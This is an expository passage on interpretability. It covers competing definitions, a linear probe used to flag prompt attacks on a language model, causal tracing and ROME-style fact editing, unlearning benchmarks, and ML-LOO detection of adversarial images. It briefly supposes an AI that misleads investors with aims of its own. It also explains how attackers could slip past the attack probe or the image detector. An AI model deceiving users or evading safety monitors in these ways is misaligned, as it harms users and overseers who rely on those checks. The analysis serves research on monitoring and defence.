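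"Ontic" means that the explanation refers to real things. Saying that the aether pushed a bottle, which then pushed a pen off the desk, gives a step-by-step explanation, but it fails because there is no aether. Similarly, the features mentioned in an explanation of a network must exist in the network, not just be a convenient way of talking. "Causal-mechanistic" means that the explanation follows the steps from cause to effect without gaps. If someone asks why a metal rod gets longer in the heat, "all metals do" only cites a law. The mechanism is that the atoms vibrate more and so sit further apart. Correlations don't qualify either. Ice cream sales and shark attacks rise together, but presumably because of hot weather. "Falsifiable", according to the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), means that the explanation makes testable predictions.

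The definition rests on a claim that networks contain explanations researchers can extract. The world has regularities, and so does the data people collect from it. A network that does well on new inputs must have learned some of them, and the steps by which it computes its output amount to an explanation of that output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal version of this the ur-explanation, after the German prefix for something original. A researcher's account is faithful to the extent that it matches the network at every stage, not only in the final answer. If the account predicts activations s₁, s₂, s₃ at successive layers and the network computes x₁, x₂, x₃, then each s should be close to the corresponding x. Their example of a successful account is the one that explains modular addition by Fourier transforms. Some other accounts match less well layer by layer, and the model's performance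 changes when researchers substitute them for the computation they describe.

Their argument borrows from the philosophy of science, where some argue that it would be a miracle if scientific theories predicted so much without being roughly true. They argue that it would likewise be a miracle if networks coped so well with new inputs without representing anything real, or if an account predicted the activations at every layer without capturing what the network does. This is a fair reason to think there is something to find, but it gives weaker support to their further claim that each network has only one ur-explanation, since two different descriptions might predict the same activations equally well.

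Erasmus and colleagues reject a strong version of the ontic view, on which explanations are part of the world. On that view, every network would have an objective explanation as soon as it existed, but that is not what people want when they call for explainable AI. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person starts with and on what that person wants to do. Even using a sparse autoencoder means relying on a theory of how networks represent features. They also conjecture, without argument, that models make little use of "alien concepts" that no human could grasp, and the whole enterprise depends on this conjecture.

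### An ability

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding how a network makes decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely or improving its design. The advantage of this definition is that people can tell when an explanation has failed. If a researcher's elegant account of how a model recalls facts doesn't help anyone predict or change what the model does, the researcher has not understood the model by this standard.

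This standard is hard to meet. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for tracing a computation through a network explain a single token, while complex behaviour can unfold over a long output. An analysis may also find one real mechanism and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. They see a clear gap between explaining a model mechanistically and controlling it reliably. Kästner and Crook (2024) are more hopeful in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They argue that safety requires showing how a system works as a whole, criticise other explanation methods for dividing it into pieces without doing so, and recommend mechanistic research as the remedy.

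Sharkey and colleagues' definition leaves open how much a person must know about a mechanism to count as understanding it. Practical goals can be almost anything, so only the phrase about knowledge of mechanisms separates understanding from a trick that works. For example, someone who restarts a frozen computer reaches a practical goal without understanding the fault.

### Whether anyone needs the concept

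With so many definitions, one option is to stop using the word "interpretability". Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that it has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can check whether a given technical property captures it. It is also unclear what people are supposed to understand. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing the article, lists the prediction itself, the inner workings that produced it, and the justification for it. The last two differ because explaining what caused a prediction does not justify it. Similarly, if someone asks a person why they gave a certain answer, even a correct account of which neurons fired would not help.

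Krishnan also argues that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other means. On this view, people who treat the lack of interpretability as the problem mistake one possible solution for the problem itself. *Trust in AI* (2022) similarly argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. For example, heart patients check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually come to rely on the device, and people bet on chess experts based on their past results, without following their reasoning.

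Erasmus and colleagues find the point about other solutions compelling, but they don't think people should therefore stop defining the word, especially when so many confuse it with explanation and understanding. Krishnan agrees that the article makes no decisive case for giving up the concept. Others complain that people trust human decision-makers who are no more interpretable than a network. Lipton replied in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) that humans can explain their actions by citing what they know about the world, which is at least part of what people mean by an explanation. He thought both sides went wrong by not pinning down their definitions.

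A track record covers only the inputs that someone has tried, and it is poor protection against a system that might be misleading its users. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an AI that recommends a stock. Its earlier tips may all have been good, but if it could have aims of its own, an investor would want to hear about the company's business. A pacemaker doesn't raise this worry. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* takes a middle position on medicine, treating opacity as a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond its original data or to help clinicians make good decisions with it.

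Krishnan's advice is sound when people can test for the real goal directly. For example, an auditor can compare a model's error rates for two ethnic groups without knowing how the model works. The advice is less useful when a model may behave differently outside the test, or when nobody can turn the goal into a test, which is the situation Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind.

### The probe that nobody can explain

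The company's probe takes the activation vector h for a prompt and computes

score = w · h + b

where w is a list of, say, 4,000 weights and b is a constant. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

If interpretability is a property of the language model, adding the probe doesn't make the model any more interpretable. The probe is a small model, but it is transparent in only one of Lipton's senses, which is that mathematicians understand how its training works. Nobody can keep 4,000 weights in mind, and the numbers they multiply have no known meaning. By Rudin's standard, the company is using one uninterpretable model to monitor another. The route from prompt to alarm also runs through a network with billions of weights, so having a short formula may not help on the view of Gambhir and colleagues.

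Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition also excludes the probe. An operator understands the word "attack", but the word classifies the prompt and doesn't explain how either model reached its output. Lipton's post hoc sense is broader and includes the probe, because it requires useful information, which an alarm provides.

The probe comes close to meeting the conditions of Ayonrinde and Jaburi. It concerns the network rather than the product around it, and anyone can test its predictions on new prompts, but it does not meet their condition on causes. Following work by Jacqueline Harding, they accept that activations represent something only if they carry the information, the model uses it, and researchers can make the model err by inserting it where it doesn't belong. As with the map of the world recovered from Llama-2, the probe's accuracy shows only that the activations carry the information.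 If the attacks in the company's data happen to be longer than ordinary prompts, the probe could be detecting length from the activations even though the model doesn't use length to determine its response. So the probe is not mechanistic interpretability in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, although they think work outside their definition may well be useful.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding in a way that seems to exclude the probe, because the company reaches a practical goal with almost no knowledge of mechanisms. Yet they count probes as part of mechanistic interpretability. The probe easily qualifies as mechanistic interpretability in the broad technical sense described by Saphra and Wiegreffe, and common usage has moved toward that sense. One participant in a discussion of the forum post *what did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023* cites the posters at a 2026 workshop as evidence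 that people now use the term even for linear probes.

Oddly, under this broad usage, the probe counts as interpretability only because it gets its input from inside the model. The company could train another classifier on the text of the prompts, and it might be just as accurate and just as hard to understand, but few people would call that interpretability.

Whether the probe counts as interpretability hardly matters for blocking attacks. The operator needs to know how many attacks it catches, how often it blocks innocent users, and whether a simpler method would work as well. The label becomes important when people draw conclusions from it. A regulator who reads that a company's safeguards are based on interpretability may assume that someone there knows why the safeguards flag a prompt. Nobody does in this case, so nobody can predict which new kinds of attack will get through or tell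 a blocked user what was wrong with their prompt. If the probe is actually detecting prompt length, attackers can evade it with short prompts. And if researchers count every accurate probe as a success for interpretability, the field could report steady progress while people understand models no better.

### Relevance as a separate judgement

Murdoch and colleagues would ask whether the probe gives a particular audience insight into its problem. There is a good case for including this question in the definition, because without it a printout of a million activations counts as an interpretation. Also, even authors who define interpretability by structure or mechanism eventually appeal to what some person can use.

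But unlike its truth, the relevance of a statement about a model depends on who reads it. If relevance is part of the definition, a finding can be an interpretation for an engineer but not for a doctor, and become one for the doctor years later when somebody discovers a use for it. Few people have probably had a practical problem that depended on how a small network does clock arithmetic, but it would be strange to conclude that the researchers who worked it out had not interpreted the network.

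The three criteria of Murdoch and colleagues also support leaving relevance out of the definition of an interpretation. Murdoch and colleagues rate interpretations by how relevant they are, which would make little sense if an interpretation had to be relevant to count as one. Leaving relevance out also makes it possible to describe a common failure, in which an interpretation is accurate but useless to its audience, like the attention heads in the prostate cancer case.

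It therefore seems better to call any output an interpretation if it describes what a model has learned or how it computes, and to judge its descriptive accuracy and its relevance separately. The printout is then a perfectly accurate interpretation that is relevant to almost nobody, but this is a minor drawback. The probe shows that the language model's activations differ in some way between attacks and ordinary prompts. This is relevant to the operator who has to block attacks, but is little help to an engineer who wants to know whether or how the model recognises them.

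## Changing a fact stored in a language model

An engineer who has to correct an outdated fact in a language model seems an obvious user of a localisation result, but knowing where the fact is stored may not show which layers to edit. For example, a model might still give FC Barcelona as Lionel Messi's club. Fine-tuning the whole model on the correction is expensive and can damage unrelated knowledge, as Park and Jo (2026) explain in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. The engineer would rather change only the weights that hold the fact, which causal tracing appears to locate. Meng and colleagues built an editing method on this idea, and it did well in their tests. A year later, Hase and colleagues found almost no connection between the layers where tracing locates a fact and the layers where edits work best.

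Researchers who edit models break a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". An edit replaces the object. A good edit also holds when someone rewords the prompt, and it doesn't change the model's answers about where Seattle's other buildings are.

### Causal tracing step by step

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run, GPT-J completes the Space Needle prompt with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923, and the researchers save all the activations. In the noised run, they add random numbers to the vectors of the building's name before the first layer. The noise is about three times the usual spread of such vectors, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001. The restored run starts from the same noised input, but at one token and layer the researchers replace the activation with the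 one saved from the clean run. The later layers then run normally. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation must contain information about the answer that the noise had destroyed.

Hase and colleagues express the recovery as a fraction, in which each term is the probability of the right answer in one of the runs:

tracing effect = (restored − noised) / (clean − noised)

An effect of 0 means that restoring the activation did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it brought back the whole of the original probability. Suppose, to take an invented value, that restoring the activation at "le" raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.600. Then

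(0.600 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.599 / 0.922 ≈ 0.65

so this one activation would recover about 65 per cent of what the noise took away. In practice, a single layer's contribution is too small to show up clearly, so Hase and colleagues restore the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers together. They repeat this across the grid and keep the highest effect in each layer, which gives every fact a profile of 28 numbers.

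The Space Needle is an extreme case. Across the 1,000 statements that Meng and colleagues traced in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

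Meng and colleagues also repeated the restorations with the feed-forward blocks at that token frozen in their noised state. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, so those vectors must normally act through the feed-forward blocks above them. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

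### How ROME rewrites a layer

Meng and colleagues' editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one weight matrix, W, in the feed-forward block of one layer. The block's other matrix expands the incoming vector into a longer list of activations, k, and W turns k into the block's output, v = Wk. The researchers treat W as a memory in which k is a key that stands for the subject and v is what the memory holds about it.

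To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs the key for the Space Needle. It places the name after 50 short random texts, records the activations at the last token each time, and averages them to get k\*. It then searches for a value v\*, an output vector that would make the model answer "Paris" if the block produced it at that token. The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the building doesn't turn into something else. Finally, ROME replaces W with

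W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k\* cancels the fraction and leaves exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction, by an amount that depends on the ratio

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

If the ratio for another building were 0.1, its output would move a tenth as far as the Space Needle's. The edit changes a subject's output more when its key is similar to the Space Needle's, and hardly at all when the keys are very different.

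Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, reproduced a case where the division makes the change to W enormous. This can happen when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt, because the denominator can become tiny. When they edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fifty-fold. A corrected version of ROME avoids this problem.

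ROME also requires choosing a layer to edit, and causal tracing guides that choice. The default for GPT-J is layer 6, because tracing effects averaged over many facts point to the early and middle layers. However, Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well. MEMIT, a later method by the same group, spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

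### Scoring an edit

Hase and colleagues give each edit three scores, which normally run from 0 to 1. Let p be the probability of the new answer before the edit and p′ its probability afterwards.

The rewrite score measures success on the prompt used for the edit, as a share of the largest possible improvement:

rewrite score = (p′ − p) / (1 − p)

If the edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.90, the score is 0.89 / 0.99, or about 0.90. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts and averages the results. The reworded prompts always keep the subject's name, so the score doesn't test whether the edit holds when a prompt only describes the subject, as in "that tower in Seattle with the revolving restaurant".

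The neighbourhood score uses prompts about similar subjects that share the original answer, such as other buildings in Seattle. The new answer should not become any more or less likely for these:

neighbourhood score = 1 − |p′ − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|)

The denominator is the largest possible change from p. If the edit also raised the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.30 for another building, the score would be 1 − 0.28 / 0.98, or about 0.71.

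### Whether the traced layer is the one to edit

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts from CounterFact, a data set that Meng and colleagues made for testing edits. GPT-J already completed all of these facts correctly. The researchers traced each fact and then edited it with ROME at each of nine layers separately. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at layer 6 should work best for facts with a strong tracing effect at that layer.

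For many facts, the tracing effect was strongest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet edits in the usual range still changed these facts. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects there were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

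They also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could account for.

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Someone who already knows which layer the edit was in gains 0.1 percentage points by also looking at the trace.

The 94.7 per cent is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the variance therefore presumably comes from the gap between the last layer and the rest, and the near-perfect scores elsewhere left little for any other factor to explain. This ceiling weakens the correlation as evidence about how models store facts. An engineer still has little use for the trace in choosing a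 layer to edit, because almost every layer works. Hase and colleagues also got similar results with the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with GPT-2 XL, with a second data set and with another localisation method.

One possible explanation was that the comparison was unfair, because tracing restores a true answer on a noised input, while an ordinary edit forces a false answer on a clean one. The researchers therefore devised four variants of the editing problem that resemble tracing more closely. In their example, GPT-J correctly places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Spain, and the ordinary edit changes its answer to Sweden.

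| Editing problem | Input | What the edit should do |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the ordinary edit) | Clean prompt | Make "Sweden" likely |
| Tracing Reversal | Clean prompt | Make the model give the answer it gives when the name is noised |
| Fact Erasure | Clean prompt | Make "Spain" unlikely |
| Fact Amplification | Clean prompt | Make "Spain" even more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Prompt with the name noised | Make "Spain" likely |

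They tried each problem with ROME, with MEMIT, and with fine-tuning restricted to one layer or to five. The choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain than before, but adding the tracing effect explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. It helped most in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, a problem of little practical use, and even there, always picking an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace. The result for Fact Erasure is perhaps the most surprising, since one would expect to need to know where a fact is to remove it.

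### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where a model carries information about the answer as it computes (tracing) is a different problem from finding where a change to the weights would best alter that answer (editing). The two locations can differ because each layer adds its output to a running sum. An edit at layer 6 may therefore be able to outweigh information that layers 16 to 20 contribute, just as someone can change a bill's total without altering its largest item.

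They hypothesize that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so, which is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured. But they note that swapping a network's layers can badly damage it, so it should matter where information enters the sum. Meng and colleagues had relied on another study, in which reordering layers changed little. Neither group has shown why an edit in the "wrong" layer works so well.

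If the questions differ, a successful edit is also poor evidence that the fact was in the place edited. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show this for truthfulness, a general behaviour rather than a single fact. They used probes to find the 16 of a small language model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated true from false answers. Adding a standard steering vector at these heads made the model more truthful, but doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

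The chosen heads' advantage is weaker evidence of location than it looks. When Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible change at each set of heads, the random sets were often just as effective as the chosen ones, and about as good as fine-tuning across all the layers. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five worked that well on their own, and the probes had not selected any of them. The chosen heads did better earlier because the steering method happened to suit them.

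### What tracing got right

Defenders of causal tracing can reply that it was meant to draw attention to the last token of the subject and to the feed-forward blocks, not to pick out a layer for each fact, and ROME does work better on average at that token than at others. Hase and colleagues accept this. They add that tracing had shown large effects for attention as well as for feed-forward blocks, so researchers needed trial edits to establish that feed-forward weights are the better target. They also note that the evidence on tokens is averaged across facts, and that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger.

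The reply seems right but limited. Tracing narrowed the search from the whole network to one token position and a band of layers, which would have been valuable to anyone designing the first editing method. But an engineer who uses that method today to edit a fact about the Space Needle gains little from tracing the fact again.

In a newer test, Park and Jo compared two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with two ordinary models of the same size. GPT-J writes from left to right, whereas masked diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. In all four models, tracing pointed to the early-to-middle feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject. When Park and Jo inserted 500 facts with MEMIT, edits to the diffusion models also worked best at that token, worked fairly well at the subject's first token, and did much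 worse after the subject.

The match was looser for layers. Edits to the diffusion models succeeded across a broad range of layers and worked best in the early-to-middle ones, which overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit in each model by measuring how well edits to them worked.

An edit could fail even when it was made in the right place. Edits to the diffusion models worked for answers of one token but deteriorated as answers got longer. To insert "Inter Miami", for example, MEMIT searches for a change that works when both words are blank. But when the model generates the answer, it also has to fill one blank when the other is already filled, and the search leaves out that case. Knowing where the fact is stored would not have revealed this problem. Performance largely recovered when Park and Jo included these partly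 filled answers in the search.

The traced layer can also depend on how the fact is worded. In GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues found that the trace for the Space Needle pointed to layer 18 with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and to layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 16, 12 and 20. Benz and colleagues don't regard these few examples as conclusive. If the pattern holds, an engineer who traces a fact before editing it has to decide which prompt's result to use.

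Something similar happens with rules. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), tracing effects peaked in earlier layers when the prompt stated a rule as a formula or a description, and in middle layers when it gave an instance of the rule.

Researchers still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026), for example, selects the six adjacent layers with the largest total effect in each model. Tracing is a reasonable default, but the gain over a simpler choice can be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to Gemma 3 succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time in the last three layers and 95.2 per cent in layers chosen by tracing. Tracing helped more on one measure of generalisation, raising the score from 70.9 to 75.0.

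### Deleting a fact

An engineer may want to remove information rather than replace it, which researchers call unlearning. For instance, the model may have memorised someone's email address. Unlearning is harder to test than editing, because a model that no longer gives out the address may still contain it.

Researchers also can't easily tell whether a method changed the right weights when nobody knows which ones those are. They can compare one localisation method with another, but both could be wrong. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing in advance which weights would store the information. They took the personal details of 1,200 fictional people from an existing data set, divided the people into six groups, and trained two language models on the details. Training on a group's details could change only that group's own 5 per cent of the eligible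 weights, chosen at random. They then tested several unlearning methods on removing details of three groups while keeping those of the other three.

They measured precision by ranking weights according to how the method had changed them, then calculating how often a random weight that held the unwanted details ranked above a random weight that did not. Chance would give 0.5. In the smaller model, SimNPO, the ordinary method that best suppressed email addresses, scored 0.515. AlphaEdit, which descends from ROME and MEMIT, was no more precise and suppressed the addresses less. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple method the true locations, it scored 0.915 and suppressed the addresses slightly better than SimNPO, with less damage to the model's general abilities.

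They then fine-tuned the models on other personal data to see whether the deleted details would come back. Many email addresses resurfaced after AlphaEdit, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after the method that used the details' known locations. SimNPO did as well as that method for phone numbers and driving licences, so precise targeting is not always necessary. Still, this is the best evidence so far that knowing where information is stored can matter. Unlike an edit, which only has to change the model's answer, a deletion has to withstand attempts to undo it.

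LACUNA doesn't show that any existing method can find the right weights. Boglioni and colleagues did not run causal tracing, and they applied AlphaEdit to early-to-middle layers because earlier research recommended them. They also scattered the details over randomly chosen individual weights, which is probably not how a model stores what it learns in normal training. That pattern would be hard to target with a method that edits particular matrices, although AlphaEdit was no more precise when they considered only the parts it could change.

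Evidence from ordinary models is less encouraging. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) located the components that a model uses for a task and compared fine-tuning only those with fine-tuning the same number of random components. The located components scored 0.736 for forgetting biological knowledge, and the random ones scored 0.716. For unlearning a simple pattern-copying skill, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952.

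According to Chen and colleagues, this happens because training moves the mechanism, so localisation done beforehand goes out of date. Attention components shifted much more than feed-forward blocks. Since factual knowledge depends mainly on feed-forward blocks, localisation may look more useful in research on facts than elsewhere.

Locating facts more accurately might still help with editing them. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the stage where a model looks up a fact from the later stage where it extracts the answer from its activations. Causal tracing identifies components that affect the output, so it can pick out the later stage. The paper hypothesizes that edits should target the lookup, because if a fact still reaches the activations, the model could extract it another way.

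### Whether the edits really worked

All these comparisons depend on how researchers score an edit, and recent work suggests that the usual scores are too high. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct wrong answers given by Llama-2-7b-chat. Such methods succeed about 96 per cent of the time in the usual tests, but the average was 38.5 per cent when the model had to answer as it would for a real user. Two methods did very badly and lowered the average. ROME succeeded 58.5 per cent of the time, and a fine-tuning method that involves no localisation succeeded 61.1 per cent of the time. On the newer Llama-3-8b, ROME did better than fine-tuning, with 69.1 per cent against 56.0.

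One cause of the inflated scores is teacher forcing, feeding the model the correct answer word by word during the test. If the model gets a word wrong, it is given the right one before it predicts the next, so one mistake doesn't lead to others. In one comparison with ROME on Llama-3-8b, removing teacher forcing lowered the score from 93.0 to 85.1 per cent.

Cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer had a larger effect. When Yang and colleagues let the same model stop by itself, its score fell from 78.3 to 55.6 per cent. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model kept repeating Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which counts as correct if the test cuts it off after "April 1st". The model in the Röntgen case had learned the fact and only failed to stop, but a user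 would still find its answer broken.

An engineer who maintains a model will also need to correct more than one fact. After 1,000 edits in a row, models edited with ROME correctly answered only about 0.1 per cent of questions about the corrected facts. The fine-tuning method averaged 40.5 per cent across three models, but it damaged much of their other knowledge.

The usual tests also leave out prompts for which the new answer would be wrong. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the example of changing Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model should not then complete the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They tested nine editing methods on Llama-3-8B. On facts based on CounterFact, the edited models gave the new answer to such negated prompts 67 to 77 per cent of the time. When the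 edit itself contained the negation ("is not English"), the models still completed the plain prompt with "English" 76 to 86 per cent of the time.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the edit creates a shortcut from the name to the new word, regardless of what else the sentence says. The results of their true-or-false test are consistent with this. After MEMIT edited the same facts in another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the model produced the new answer 93.4 per cent of the time but correctly classified a statement of the new fact only 37.3 per cent of the time.

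The problem was smaller on another data set, where the Llama models gave the new answer to negated prompts only 4 to 8 per cent of the time, though fewer of the ordinary edits succeeded there too. Part of the failure may also come from a general weakness with negation, since an unedited model might well complete the Darrieux prompt with "French".

Tests of whether an edit leaves other facts alone have faults too. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the questions a common benchmark uses for these tests. Before any edit, Llama-3-8B's answers matched the expected ones on only about 33 per cent of the questions, so for the rest there was no correct knowledge to preserve. Teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer as the model predicts the next one, hid the difference between the two groups. The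 unedited model got 40.6 per cent of the answer tokens right in the first group and 37.6 per cent in the second, because a model given "Massachusetts" will often continue with "Institute of Technology", whatever the question was.

They recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, without using a reference answer. The neighbourhood score of Hase and colleagues already compares these probabilities, but only for the new answer. If an edit to the Space Needle's location also made the model place another Seattle building in Chicago, that score might not change.

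### What the editor needed to know

The engineer needs to know which change to the weights will have only the desired effect. After the edit, the model should name Inter Miami as Messi's club however the question is worded, stop there, and still give the correct clubs for his former teammates. Trial edits on facts with known answers show this more directly than causal tracing does, and they also show how strong the change should be and how many edits the model can tolerate. In Murdoch and colleagues' terms, a trace of where information about the Space Needle flows can have high descriptive accuracy but little relevance to someone choosing a layer to edit.

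Sharkey and colleagues expected that editing a fact would require isolating its mechanism and understanding it well enough to avoid side effects. ROME can change an answer without meeting that requirement, but the problems with negation and repeated edits suggest that Sharkey and colleagues were right about the side effects.

Trial edits reveal only the side effects that someone thinks to test for, so knowing the mechanism could help find others. Benz and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 XL. Before any edit, a word associated with South Africa first appeared among the model's top ten candidates for Elon Musk's birthplace at layer 39. After they used ROME to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. This single case suggests that the edited model computes its answer differently from how it computed the original one. An engineer who knew this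 would have reason to try prompts that depend on the fact without asking for it directly, such as whether Musk was born in Europe.

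## Detecting altered images from feature attributions

A security operator who guards an image classifier wants to know whether someone has altered each incoming picture to fool the classifier. The operator doesn't want to change the model.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker constructs to make a model give a wrong answer. With images, the change is often too small for a person to see. The attacker starts from an image x that the classifier F gets right and looks for another image x\* such that

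F(x\*) ≠ F(x) and ‖x\* − x‖ < ε

where ‖x\* − x‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. Size can mean the largest change to any one pixel, the straight-line distance between the two images, or the number of pixels that differ. With the largest-change measure and an ε of 8/255, no pixel moves by more than 8 of the 255 steps between its darkest and brightest values.

Attackers with access to the network usually use its gradients to alter an image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel by one step in the direction that makes the right answer less likely. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within a set limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) searches for the smallest change that works, and has a setting for how confident the network should be in its wrong answer.

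### From a map to one number

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, noticed that an altered image can look the same as the original while its attribution map looks very different. They made their maps with the leave-one-out method, which masks one pixel at a time, runs the classifier again, and records how far the probability of the predicted class drops:

φᵢ(x) = f(x)_c − f(x₍ᵢ₎)_c

Here c is the class the model predicts for the unmasked image, f(x)_c is its probability, and x₍ᵢ₎ is the image with pixel i set to zero. The scores of altered images were more spread out. Yang and colleagues measured this with the interquartile range, the distance between the scores a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking:

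IQR = Q(0.75) − Q(0.25)

The simplest version of their detector flags any image whose IQR is above a threshold.

In an invented example, a classifier labels the clean version of a six-pixel picture a cat with probability 0.95 and the altered version a dog with probability 0.60.

| Masked pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image: probability of "cat" | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
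| Clean image: score | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Altered image: probability of "dog" | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Altered image: score | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

With six scores, the IQR is the second largest minus the second smallest. That gives 0.02 − 0.00 = 0.02 for the clean image and 0.25 − (−0.05) = 0.30 for the altered one, so a threshold of 0.10 would separate them.

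Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region near the boundary between two classes, where a small change can alter the model's prediction. This suggests that an attacker could evade the detector by continuing until the model is 99 per cent sure of "dog". Masking one pixel may then barely change the output, and the spread shrinks to that of a clean image. They found that the IQR does fail to detect such high-confidence attacks.

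They therefore looked at inner layers too. An altered image starts out almost identical to the original and drifts away from it gradually as it passes through the network, so neurons in the middle layers may still show uncertainty that has disappeared from the output. For a neuron n with activation fₙ, the score of pixel i is

φᵢ(x) = fₙ(x) − fₙ(x₍ᵢ₎)

The detector, called ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out), computes the IQR for each of many neurons and combines them into one score using a logistic regression trained on clean and altered images. The inner layers need no extra runs, since every masked run already computes their activations. But each input number is masked in a separate run, so a photo of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each needs 3,072 masked runs.

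### Detection rates in 2019

Yang and colleagues tested ML-LOO on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photos in 10 and 100 classes. They used six attacks, including one that uses only the classifier's decisions and one that changes only a few pixels. For each attack they made 2,000 altered images and, together with the originals, used half to train the detector and half to test it.

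The results below are for CIFAR-10 and a 20-layer network. AUC is the chance that a random altered image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The other columns show how many altered images a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1 or 5 per cent of clean ones.

| Attack | ML-LOO, AUC | ML-LOO, 5% false alarms | ML-LOO, 1% false alarms | Best of three rivals, 1% false alarms |
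|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.995 | 98% | 86% | 57% |
| PGD | 0.999 | 98% | 96% | 54% |
| FGSM | 0.997 | 99% | 82% | 29% |

False alarms matter to the operator as much as detections. Suppose attackers have altered one image in every thousand. Among 100,000 images, a detector that catches 86 per cent of altered images at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent finds 86 of the 100 altered images but also flags 999 clean ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms are real. The operator could not tell this from an AUC of 0.995. On CIFAR-100, with a deeper network, ML-LOO caught only 7 per cent of C&W images at the same false-alarm rate.

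The detector also had an advantage in these tests because it had trained on the attack it had to catch. When Yang and colleagues trained it only on C&W images and allowed 5 per cent false alarms, it caught 97 per cent of the images from the decision-only attack but only 14 per cent of those from FGSM. Even after training on C&W images of mixed confidence, it caught 42 per cent of such images, while the rival detectors caught at most 17 per cent. *NeuroTrace* (2026) still describes detectors trained on known attacks as prone to missing attacks they were not trained on.

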